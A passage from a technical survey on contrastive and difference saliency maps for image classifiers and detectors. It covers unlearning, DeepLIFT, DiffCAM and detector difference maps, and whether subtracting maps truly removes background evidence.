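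A more basic doubt is whether the reference differs from the photograph in places that matter for recognising the object. An alteration of total size 0.25, spread over the 150,000 or so values of a standard colour photograph, is far too small to see. It resembles an adversarial perturbation, an invisible change that makes a network misclassify an image. Khakzar and colleagues searched for such perturbations in a small unpruned network, and found that a retrained network could easily do without the pixels they changed most. When they first removed the units that were silent on the original image, the perturbations moved to more useful pixels. UNI searches the whole network, so its reference may also differ from the photograph in places that matter little. The insertion results are evidence against this, but they are not conclusive.

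### When a class is forgotten and the map stays the same

One might expect unlearning a class to change a network's saliency map for a picture of that class a lot. Chang and colleagues compared the maps before and after unlearning. To remove the class, they applied relevance propagation to images of it and listed the most relevant units in one fully connected layer. They then counted how often each unit appeared in the lists and set the weights leading into the most frequent ones to zero. The procedure needs no retraining.

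The unlearning worked well. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-50, zeroing the weights into about 10% of the layer's units cut accuracy on the chosen class from 0.96 to 0.01, while accuracy on the other 99 classes went from 0.82 to 0.81. But the relevance maps for the forgotten class changed little and still highlighted the main object. On handwritten digits the change was easier to see, with many more pixels counting against the class. Chang and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not subtract them or measure how similar they were.

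They attribute the small change on CIFAR-100 to the number of classes. They argue that a network that has to separate 100 classes has less spare capacity, so disabling a few units is enough to lose a class, and the many remaining units still respond to the whole object.

A simpler explanation is the position of the edit. Chang and colleagues changed only a fully connected layer, which comes after all the convolutional layers, so the edited network computes exactly the same convolutional feature maps as before, with the same ReLU masks. The edit can still change how much relevance each pixel gets, but many maps barely show this. Suppose the zebra score is 10, with 6 from the stripes and 4 from the legs, and the horse score is 8. If an edit halves both contributions to 3 and 2, the zebra score drops to 5 and the network predicts "horse". But if software rescales each map to fill the colour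 scale, the maps from before and after the edit look identical.

A small difference between two maps is therefore only a weak sign that the change to the network was small or that the evidence for the class was unimportant. The edit may instead lie above the features, the attribution method may be insensitive to it, or rescaling may have hidden its effect. Reporting the change in the class score beside the difference map, and subtracting the maps before any rescaling, would rule out some of these explanations.

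The CIFAR-100 result also bears on a more literal kind of difference map, which would subtract the feature maps of an edited, fine-tuned or unlearned copy from those of the original:

$$D(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c\,\big(A^k(u,v) - A'^k(u,v)\big)$$

None of the methods described here does this. Ablation-CAM comes closest, but it compares scores, and UNI compares outputs. The edit that Chang and colleagues used would leave $D$ at zero everywhere, even though the network had almost completely lost the class. A step on all the weights, as in UNI, would change the feature maps, but it could change the grass channels as well as the stripe channels, and then the background would not cancel. Fine-tuning could also make a channel detect something else, so that $A^k$ and $A'^k$ would no longer describe the same feature. The subtraction would work as intended only if the edit changed the features specific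 to the class and left the others almost unchanged.

### Averaging over changed networks instead

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) also computes maps from changed copies of a network, but it averages them, much as SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of an image. Each copy of the network has random noise added to its weights. A combined version, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the weights and the image. Bykov and colleagues reason that shifting the boundary between classes has much the same effect as shifting the image relative to the boundary. They report that both methods clearly outperformed the baselines.

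With $N$ noisy copies of the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, the average and the difference are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(f_{\theta_i}, x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(f_\theta, x) - A(f_{\theta'}, x)$$

As with SmoothGrad, averaging reduces grain but leaves steady background, which subtraction removes. If the lawn scores 6 in the original network and in every copy, subtracting a copy's map brings it to 0. If a speck scores 4 in the original and randomly 4 or −4 in the copies, averaging shrinks it toward 0, but subtracting one copy's map gives either 0 or 8. Subtracting the map of a single randomly disturbed network would therefore tend to make the grain worse.

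*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) tests several methods with ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and its measurements fit this account. One score, infidelity, is the error a map makes in predicting how the output responds to changes in the image. Another, Focus, measures how much a map concentrates on the right parts of a mosaic of photographs.

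| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 |
| FusionGrad | 58.5 | 0.634 |
| Softened backward pass | 6.0 | 0.746 |
| Softened backward pass with FusionGrad's averaging | 10.1 | 0.691 |

FusionGrad reduced the error by about 30%, but its maps were no better concentrated on the right photographs than the plain gradient's. Satkiewicz and colleagues propose softening the backward pass. Their method leaves the forward calculation unchanged and replaces the hard on–off switching of ReLU and max-pooling with gradual switching in the backward pass. It improved both scores far more than averaging did, and adding FusionGrad's noise to it made both worse.

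## Keeping the network and comparing features with reference images or other objects

Switching off part of a network can give later layers a combination of activations that no real photograph produces. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any intervention on an internal component has this problem, because the activations inside a network almost completely determine one another. For example, a channel that responds to stripes and one that responds to black-and-white contrast rise together in real photographs, and setting only the stripe channel to zero breaks that link.

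The best argument for leaving the network unchanged and taking the comparison from data is that the network people actually use produces every activation. The reference can be a blank image, a group of other photographs, or the other objects in the same scene. If the explained image and the reference photographs all contain lawns, for example, the lawn features should cancel.

### DeepLIFT and the reference input

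The idea goes back to DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the same network on the image and on a reference input, and record how far each unit's activation $t$ moves from its reference value $t^0$. The contributions of the units $x_i$ that feed it must add up to that change:

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t = t - t^0$$

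Dividing a contribution by $\Delta x_i$ gives a multiplier, which works like a derivative over a finite step. Multipliers combine along a route through the network by the chain rule, so one backward pass gives every pixel's contribution. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

For the unit $h = \max(0,\,1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0 for each, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 at the reference to −1. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½. Each input lowered the sum by 1, so each contributes −½ to the output. The gradient is zero for both inputs because the ReLU is off. Setting just one input back to 0 also leaves the output at 0, so switching inputs off one at a time would give both a contribution of zero.

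The Rescale rule can also miss an input's contribution. In a small network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 5 and 3 and references of 0, it attributes the entire output to the 3. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and attributes 1.5 to each input.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of the pixels to turn one digit into another. They erased the pixels whose scores for the original digit most exceeded their scores for the new one. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule beat the other backpropagation methods, and it did worse with the Rescale rule. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which they took as a sign that saturation is uncommon on these digits. Since Integrated Gradients used the same all-zero reference, DeepLIFT's lead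 probably came from its handling of opposing evidence.

A black reference does little to remove background from a saliency map, because a lawn differs from black just as a zebra does. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) cites a proof by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero reference equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms. Using a feature's average as the reference can give a very different result from using zero. In the paper's simulation, a feature that equals its average of 2 contributes 2 relative to zero and nothing relative to the average.

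### Taking the reference from data

Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution method has a reference, whether or not anyone states it. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used zeros for images of digits, because the background is black. For DNA, they used the typical frequency of each letter or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. They left open how to compute a good reference from data.

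The choice of reference has a large effect on the results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with three references. The DiffID score, which measures faithfulness (higher is better), was 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets. None was best in every case, but references closer to the data distribution tended to do better. References drawn at random from each feature's valid range often did no better than a random ranking of the features. In particle physics, according to *FRInGe* (2026), averaging over real background events gave more meaningful results than a zero reference.

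A reference can also come from the opposite class. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that detect cancer in microscope slides. The slides are cut into patches and turned into feature vectors. They drew their references from 30 slides of the opposite class because the alternatives had drawbacks. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning for such a classifier, the dataset average leans towards the most common class, and random patches may belong to the same class as the slide being explained. Their method also replaces the class score with the squared distance between the logits of the slide and those of the reference.

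To test a map, Vu and colleagues began with opposite-class patches and swapped in the slide's own patches in order of saliency, tracking how soon the classifier gave the right label. On breast-cancer slides with a classifier called CLAM, their method reached 0.950. Ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same reference reached 0.891, and the plain gradient, which needs no reference, reached 0.893. The opposite-class reference alone therefore brought no improvement over the gradient, and the gain came from the method's new score. With a simpler classifier, all three methods reached between 0.961 and 0.965. Vu and colleagues did not test opposite-class references against the kinds they had rejected.

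Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, use two reference groups. The corpus contains examples of what the user is asking about, and the foil contains what to compare it with. If $s(x,x')$ is the cosine similarity between the network's features for two images, the score to explain is

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{x^c\in\mathcal C} s(x,x^c) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(x,x^{(i)})$$

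where $\mathcal C$ is the corpus and $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$ is the foil. Any ordinary attribution method can then map this score. It equals the match between the image's features and a direction that points away from the foil's average and towards the corpus's.

The foil mattered most on X-rays of bones and joints, which the network sorted into normal and abnormal. With Integrated Gradients, subtracting similarity to the foil raised the insertion score from 0.653 to 0.807 and lowered the deletion score from 0.500 to 0.330. A corpus of 20 images was enough, since adding more barely changed the results. But on CIFAR-10, a map of plain similarity to the image itself had a slightly better insertion score, 0.403 against 0.386. Lin and colleagues also note that the method cannot explain a corpus that the network has learned nothing about.

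### DiffCAM

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the comparison with a group into the formula for CAM. To explain why, Li and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts whether students pass a language test and relies mainly on writing. One student writes as well as the average student who passes, but reads poorly, and the classifier predicts a fail. A gradient points to writing, because the prediction is most sensitive to it. Li and colleagues consider reading the better explanation, because that is where this student differs from those who pass.

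DiffCAM averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over the whole image, which gives a vector $z$ with one number per channel. It does the same for $n$ reference images, giving vectors $\hat z^{(i)}$ with mean $\mu$. It then looks for the direction $w$ along which the target lies far from the group's mean while the group itself varies little:

$$J(w) = \frac{\big(w^\top (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(w^\top(\hat z^{(i)}-\mu)\big)^2}$$

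The solution is

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad S_v = \sum_i (\hat z^{(i)}-\mu)(\hat z^{(i)}-\mu)^\top$$

The matrix $S_v$ records how the channels vary within the group. With fewer images than channels it has no inverse, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal. The entries of $w^*$ then take the place of CAM's class weights:

$$M(u,v) = \sum_k w^*_k A_k(u,v)$$

For example, a photograph of a zebra might be divided into three equal regions, showing the flank, neck and lawn. The stripe channel has activations of 8 on the flank and 4 on the neck, the mane channel has 6 on the neck, and the grass channel has 9 on the lawn. Averaged over the three regions, the channels have values of 4, 2 and 3. If the channels vary independently, each channel's weight is its average in the photograph minus its mean in the reference group, divided by its variation in that group. For horses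 on lawns, the channel means are 0, 2 and 1, and the variations are 1, 1 and 8. For horses in stables, the means are 0, 2 and 0, and the variations are 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Reference group | Stripe weight | Mane weight | Grass weight | Flank | Neck | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses on lawns | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 32 | 16 | 2.25 |
| Horses in stables | 4 | 0 | 6 | 32 | 16 | 54 |

When the reference images show horses on lawns, the grass almost vanishes from the map. This photograph has more grass than average, but the amount varies so much within the group that the grass hardly stands out. If the reference images show horses in stables instead, the lawn becomes the brightest part of the map.

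DiffCAM doesn't use class scores or output weights, so it works on networks that learned from unlabelled images and have no classes, such as MoCo-v3 and DINO. It can also compare an image with others of its own class. Li and colleagues took handwritten zeros that a network had misclassified, mostly as sixes, and used ordinary zeros as the reference. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves.

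Without the output weights, a channel that the classifier doesn't use can dominate the map if it sets the image apart from the group, and randomising the output layer leaves the map unchanged. Features that the image lacks are also hard to show, and the student's poor reading is a deficit of this kind. If the target is a horse and the reference group is zebras, the stripe channel gets a large negative weight, but it is inactive all over the horse and so adds nothing to the map.

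Li and colleagues measured how well the maps located objects in 500 ImageNet photographs, using the 100 most similar class averages as the reference group. They also trained one Inception-v3 network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and another to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and compared the maps with areas annotators had marked. The score below is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a map covers the marked area and little else.

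| Map | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAM | 0.741 | 0.794 | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.366 | 0.071 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.467 | 0.076 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.634 | 0.726 | 0.466 | 0.076 |
| Score-CAM | 0.709 | 0.771 | 0.328 | 0.072 |

On ImageNet, DiffCAM practically tied with Layer-CAM, which needs no reference images. It had a clearer lead on the X-rays, where Integrated Gradients (0.317 and 0.063) and Guided Backpropagation (0.174 and 0.072) also scored lower. Chest X-rays probably suit DiffCAM because healthy and diseased chests look alike apart from the disease. But its lead over Grad-CAM on pneumonia was only 0.025, measured on a single trained network, and no method located pneumothorax well.

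DiffCAM did well at marking the parts that distinguish one bird species from another. When the two species were similar, the parts marked in its maps for each species overlapped more than the best competitor's did (0.20 against 0.15). When the second species was chosen at random, a competitor scored slightly higher than DiffCAM (0.20 against 0.18).

The supplement to *DiffCAM* shows how the reference group changes the map. For a picture of an Airedale terrier and a cow, the map highlighted the terrier when the reference group was water buffalo and the cow when it was Lakeland terriers. For a picture of a car, the map highlighted a bridge when the reference was the single most similar image, but the body of the car when more images were used.

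### Other objects in the same scene

An object detector finds many objects in one image and gives each a box, a class and a confidence score, so the reference can come from the image itself. Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025), in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, start from ODAM, a method that multiplies gradients by feature maps at each location to make a separate map for each detected object. If $H_i$ is the map for object $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference map is

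$$\Delta_i = \max\big(0,\; H_i - \max_{n\ne i} H_n\big)$$

A pixel keeps a positive score only if it scores higher for the target than for every other object. Suppose the target is a person riding a horse, and a pixel on the rider's leg scores 0.8 for the person, 0.7 for the horse and 0.1 for a dog. Subtracting the highest other score leaves 0.1, whereas subtracting the average of the other two would leave 0.4. Because the scores are rescaled first, a pixel with equal scores for two objects is equally important relative to each object's peak, but it may not affect the detector equally for both.

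In a photograph with a rider, a horse and a dog, the unclipped maps showed that the detectors FCOS and DETR linked the rider's legs mainly to the person. For Faster R-CNN, the legs mattered about equally to the person and the horse, so they appeared neutral. After clipping, a viewer could not tell such pixels from ones that don't matter to any object.

Xia and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests with FCOS on COCO images that contained several confidently detected objects. They tracked the target's confidence and the average confidence of the other objects. A good map should change the target's score a lot and the other scores very little. Each cell gives the result as a percentage, before and after subtraction.

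| Base map | Target, deletion (lower is better) | Target, insertion (higher is better) | Others, deletion (higher is better) | Others, insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 94.88 → 93.76 | 9.40 → 7.84 | 89.54 → 91.01 | 7.23 → 5.99 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 64.91 → 65.24 | 25.67 → 26.33 | 94.99 → 95.70 | 2.66 → 3.10 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 60.84 → 61.40 | 26.86 → 37.16 | 96.27 → 98.44 | 2.68 → 1.94 |
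| ODAM | 61.27 → 60.74 | 46.06 → 44.25 | 96.12 → 99.01 | 3.14 → 1.58 |

SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++ are versions of Grad-CAM that account for location. Subtraction protected the other objects in seven of the eight comparisons. With ODAM, deleting the marked pixels lowered confidence in the other objects by about 1%, down from about 4%. The effect on the target was mixed, with every base map getting worse on one of its two measures. Insertion fell for ODAM and Grad-CAM, and deletion worsened slightly for the other two. Xia and colleagues attribute ODAM's fall to the smaller area that the difference map highlights. This is plausible because pixels shared by two overlapping cows may be necessary for detecting either one. But their version also leaves out ODAM's smoothing step, so the ODAM results combine the effects of subtraction and of removing smoothing.

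### What someone has to choose

Leaving the network alone does not remove the need for a choice.

| Comparison | What someone has to choose | What cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Its colour or fill | Only what the blank image shares with the photograph |
| Reference group | Which images, and how many | Features at the level typical of the group |
| Other objects | Which detections to count | Pixels that matter as much to another object |
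| Edited network | Which units or weights to change, by how much, and what to put in their place | Whatever the edit does not affect |

Editing the network often requires reference data too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's activation and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A popular alternative is to replace the activation with its average over a reference dataset. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this keeps the model closer to its usual activations and deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. This kind of edit requires choosing reference images as well as the units to edit, but it tests whether the output depends on those units, which comparing features alone cannot do.

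Keeping the network fixed does not guarantee that it behaves normally either, because a black image, or a blend of a black image and a photograph, can be as unlike the training data as an edited set of activations. The case for leaving the network unchanged is therefore stronger when the references are real photographs, as in DiffCAM, than when the reference is a blank image, as in DeepLIFT. It is weaker still for a reference that UNI builds by unlearning.

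*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) observes that stating a reference makes explicit which question an attribution answers. Several references may be reasonable, however. For a weather model, the paper suggests the average conditions for the same day of the year, a reference forecast or another run from the same set of forecasts. The average would help explain why the model predicts an unusually hot day, and another run would help explain why two forecasts for that day disagree.

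## Whether the part that cancels is really background

The reference determines what cancels, which may be lawn, fur or half the animal. Anyone who reads a difference map as the original map with the background removed makes five assumptions:

- The two signals respond equally to the background and share nothing else.
- The two maps are on the same scale.
- Contributions add up, so taking away one region's share leaves the others as they were.
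- The part that the signals share has no effect on the decision.
- Dropping the negative values loses nothing of interest.

Each of these holds for some networks and methods and fails for others.

### What the two signals share

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, made the most literal attempt to estimate a background and subtract it. They wanted to draw boxes around objects with a network that had learned only from class labels, and they noticed that CAM-based methods often marked the woods behind a bird or the ocean around a ship. So they ranked all the classes by probability and drew a CAM map for each. Maps of the most likely classes marked parts of the object, while maps of the least likely ones marked its surroundings. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a class comes last only if its weights avoid the object's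 features. If $c_1$ is the most likely of $K$ classes and $c_K$ the least likely, their best map for ImageNet was

$$M = M^{c_1} - \sum_{k=K-9}^{K} M^{c_k}$$

The table gives the percentage of images for which the network got the class or the box wrong.

| Map used to draw the box | ImageNet | CUB-200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 54.17 | 50.55 |
| Least likely class, signs reversed | 52.30 | 52.71 |
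| Most likely minus least likely | 50.77 | 49.19 |
| Most likely minus ten least likely | 49.83 | 48.07 |
| All classes, with weights that fall from positive to negative down the ranking | 52.57 | 47.60 |

Subtraction clearly improved the boxes, but it probably did more than remove background. On ImageNet, the reversed map of the least likely class outperformed the map of the predicted class. A CAM map adds up to its class's logit, apart from any bias term, so the map of a very unlikely class probably has large negative values on the object. Subtracting those values makes the object brighter. The ten-class version also does more than cancel shared values. If a lawn scores 6 in every class's map, subtracting one map brings it to 0, and subtracting ten brings it to −54. That helps produce a tight box, but it does not describe how the network computed its score.

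What the maps share also depends on which classes the network can predict. On ImageNet, using all the classes worked less well. Yang and colleagues attribute this to high-ranked classes whose maps mark other objects in the picture, such as a hand. On CUB-200, every class is a bird species, so the maps of other likely classes marked more of the same bird, and adding them helped.

When two classes are closely related, much of the evidence that cancels comes from the object itself. Visser and colleagues interpret the concepts that raised both the beagle and the foxhound logits as general evidence for a hound or a dog. To test this, they removed the two concepts that ranked highest in a contrast and measured the effect on the gap between the two classes and on the gap between a wider group, such as dogs, and everything else. For beagle against foxhound, the removal also disturbed the network's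 evidence for "dog". The effect was more specific to the pair when the rival class was less related to the beagle, and sweeps for 12 target classes showed the same trend.

*CASE* gives the example of a tiger shark and a great white shark, which share marine features. Those features could be the water or the fins, and the calculation treats both alike.

### What subtraction does to sums

Many attribution methods satisfy an axiom that Sarpong and Commey call completeness, which requires the values in a map to add up to the score minus its value at the reference input. Take that reference value as zero, and suppose one map $R$ adds up to the score $S$ and another map $R'$ to the score $S'$. Then

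$$\sum_i (R_i - R'_i) = S - S'$$

The pixel values in the difference map add up to the gap between the two scores. If a method first rescales both maps to the same total, as contrastive Excitation Backprop does, the values add up to zero whatever the gap, so the map no longer shows how strongly the network prefers one side.

Clipping the negative values also changes the sums. Let $P$ be the total of the positive values in a difference map and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. Without rescaling, $P - N = S - S'$, so the clipped map sums to $S - S' + N$ and overstates $S - S'$ by $N$. With rescaling, $P = N$, so clipping discards as much as it keeps. If each map summed to 1 before subtraction, $P$ is the largest difference between the shares that the two maps give to any one region. It measures how differently the maps are spread over the picture and has no fixed relation to the score.

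### Grass that the network used and the map leaves out

A small change to the earlier zebra example shows the error. The zebra score is still $h_1 - h_2$, and $h_1$ still gets 6 from stripes and 4 from grass, but $h_2$ now gets only 1 from an elephant's trunk and 1 from grass.

| | Stripes | Trunk | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to $h_1$ | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Contribution to $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
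| Contribution to the score $h_1 - h_2$ | 6 | −1 | 3 | 8 |
| Zebra map, total 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Dual map, total 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| After clipping | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Removing the grass lowers the score from $10 - 2 = 8$ to $6 - 1 = 5$. The grass therefore supplied 3 of the 8 points, but its attribution is negative before clipping and zero in the finished map.

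The difference map is the same as in the earlier example, where $h_2$ received 5 from the trunk and 5 from grass. In that example, removing the grass would have raised the score from 0 to 1. The method therefore produces the same map for a case where the grass helped the zebra class and one where it hurt.

The cause is the scale. If grass adds $g_1$ to $h_1$ and $g_2$ to $h_2$, its real contribution is $g_1 - g_2$, but the rescaled maps compare $g_1/h_1$ with $g_2/h_2$. Grass that supports the class gets a negative value whenever

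$$g_1 > g_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g_1}{h_1} < \frac{g_2}{h_2}$$

Both can be true only if $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$, so useful background is most at risk of disappearing when the evidence for the class outweighs the evidence against it. Multiplying each map by its own total before subtracting fixes the example, because $10 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.5 = 3$.

Contrastive relevance propagation has the same problem when it uses the positive-weights rule. It starts both maps at the class score of 8, so the grass gets $3.2 - 4 = -0.8$, which clipping removes. Zhang and colleagues found that their maps pointed to objects less accurately when the two maps' totals were not equal, but a map that correctly locates the zebra can still be wrong about the grass's contribution.

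CASE instead scales the rivals' average gradient so that subtracting it from the target's gradient leaves a remainder perpendicular to that average. With this scaling, equal evidence may not cancel. Suppose the target's gradient is 2 for grass and 3 for stripes, and the rivals' average is 2 for grass and 1 for stripes. The scaling factor is $(2\times2 + 3\times1)/(2^2+1^2) = 1.4$, which leaves −0.8 for grass and 1.6 for stripes. Plain subtraction would leave 0 for grass and 2 for stripes.

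### Contributions that do not add up

In the zebra example, each region adds a fixed amount to each unit. Real networks also contain units that respond only to combinations of features. Suppose the zebra logit is $\max(0,\, s + g - 1)$, where $s$ is 1 if the picture contains stripes and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is defined the same way for grass. This unit is active only if both are present. Let the horse logit be $0.5\,g$.

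With both stripes and grass present, the zebra logit is 1 and the horse logit is 0.5. Integrated Gradients with an empty reference splits the zebra logit equally, assigning 0.5 to stripes and 0.5 to grass, and assigns the whole horse logit of 0.5 to grass. The difference map therefore has 0.5 on the stripes and 0 on the grass, and its total equals the gap between the logits. But removing the grass reduces both logits to 0, which eliminates the gap.

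A map whose values add up correctly can therefore still be wrong about what would happen if part of the image were missing. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions describe causal effects only under further assumptions, which studies rarely state. Finding out whether a cancelled region mattered requires changing it and running the network again.

### Evidence that networks use the background

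Raising every logit equally doesn't change the softmax output. If backgrounds only did this, moving an object from one background to another would never change a prediction. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, ran such a test on 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li cut eight kinds of animal and vehicle out of photographs, pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and matched each kind of object with a different kind of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the matching that lowered their accuracy most, then tested that matching on the other half with new photographs.

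Pasting can confuse a classifier, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than 8. The 14 remaining classifiers were right 50.3% of the time on random matchings, 43.7% on the hardest and 57.7% on the easiest. All the matchings used the same objects and backgrounds, so the differences in accuracy came from how they were combined.

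The effect depended heavily on the object and the background. For the classifiers used to choose the matching, putting an airplane in front of a building lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points compared with plain grey, while putting it in front of clouds lowered accuracy by 4. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused the largest drops. After Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining matching lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy also tended to lose more. The experiment shows that background can matter a great deal, but not that it matters for every object or equally in every network.

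When a building leads a network to classify an airplane as a truck, the building has a negative value in a map of airplane minus truck, so clipping negative values removes the reason for the mistake from the map.

Some datasets deliberately tie the class to the background. In Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that networks with ordinary training classified 96.8% of its test images correctly overall, but only 75.8% in the worst combination of bird and background. On UrbanCars, where both the scene and a nearby object correlate with the type of car, the figures were 94.7% and 47.7%. A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds treats water as evidence for "waterbird" and against "landbird", so water should remain when one class is subtracted from the other. A method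 that removed it would hide a fault that the user needs to find.

Other networks rely very little on the background. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), an ordinary classifier scored 97.14% with the background removed, nearly the same as on the unaltered images. A diffusion classifier, which picks the label that lets an image generator reconstruct the picture with the least error, scored 81.30%. Its error adds up over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object. Training can also reduce reliance on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a procedure that cuts out each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, which breaks the link between background and class. If such training succeeded completely, the background would no longer affect the choice between classes, and removing it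 from a map would be harmless.

A further difficulty is that background evidence spreads beyond the background's location as it passes through the network. Wang and Lu ran each network on a picture and on a copy with the background or another cue removed or replaced. At each layer in turn, they replaced the original's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the class score. From about 60% of the way through a typical network, the swap had little effect, because the cue's influence had already spread to other locations.

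CAM, Grad-CAM and DiffCAM usually work on the last convolutional layer, and a cell in that layer over the bird may carry information about the water around it. Subtraction could clear every cell outside the bird and still leave the water's influence in the map, where it would look like evidence from the bird.

### Clean maps of networks that depend on the background

A map that highlights only the object doesn't show that the network relies on the object. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) compared gradient maps with the effect of noise in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Some of the networks included a fixed rule, adapted from Conway's Game of Life, that adjusts each unit according to the activity around its position in the layer below. Cohen and Gilmore measured how much stronger the gradient was per pixel on the digit than off it. They then replaced either digit pixels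 or an equal number of background pixels with random noise.

| Network | Gradient on digit relative to background | Accuracy, no noise | Noise on digit | Noise on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with the rule | 13 times | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 3 times | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected, with the rule | 5 times | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Fully connected, ordinary | 2 times | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% |

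In the fully connected network with the rule, the gradient favoured the digit in every test image. But noise on the background lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for noise on the digit. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the rule itself, almost no gradient remained. The clean map came from the rule's built-in sensitivity near pen strokes, and was little evidence of what the network had learned to use. The ordinary convolutional network showed a similar mismatch without the rule. Only the convolutional network with the rule had both a clean map and little dependence on the background.

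*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) gives examples of highly accurate models whose performance fell more with noise in the background than with noise on the object.

Noise is an imperfect test, because on a blank background it adds false strokes as well as removing information. Blank space also helps identify a digit, since the gaps on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8. In the ordinary convolutional network, noise at least three pixels away from the digit left accuracy at 86.2%, so the network seems to be more sensitive to noise close to the strokes than further out.

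None of these maps involved subtraction, so the experiment does not measure how often difference maps are misleading. But it does undermine the inference that a network ignores the background because its map is clean. That inference is even riskier with difference maps, because the subtraction itself may have made the map look clean.

### When "why this class and not that one?" is a good answer

Defenders of contrastive maps can accept most of this. They hold that the map should explain why the network favours one class over another, so evidence that supports both classes does not belong in it, whether it comes from the lawn or from the animal. *Why this and not that?* (2025) takes a similar idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that such an explanation should set the causes of one outcome against the absence of corresponding causes of the other. Defenders who argue this way give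 up the claim that the cancelled part is background, and claim only that it does not help to separate the two classes.

For a difference between two logits, that narrower claim has a proof. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), which deals with text classifiers, takes the difference between the two classes' output weights, $u = w_c - w_k$, and keeps only the part of the last layer's activations $h$ that lies along it:

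$$h_u = \frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

The discarded part, $h - h_u$, is orthogonal to $u$, so removing it changes neither $S_c - S_k$ nor the odds between the two classes.

The proof covers only those two classes. Suppose the logits are 9 for zebra, 7 for horse and 8 for elephant, and that grass contributes 3 to zebra, 3 to horse and nothing to elephant. Grass correctly cancels in a map of zebra minus horse, because the zebra logit exceeds the horse logit by 2 with or without it. But without the grass, the logits are 6, 4 and 8, and the network predicts "elephant". A reader who concludes from the map that the grass made no difference to the prediction would therefore be wrong.

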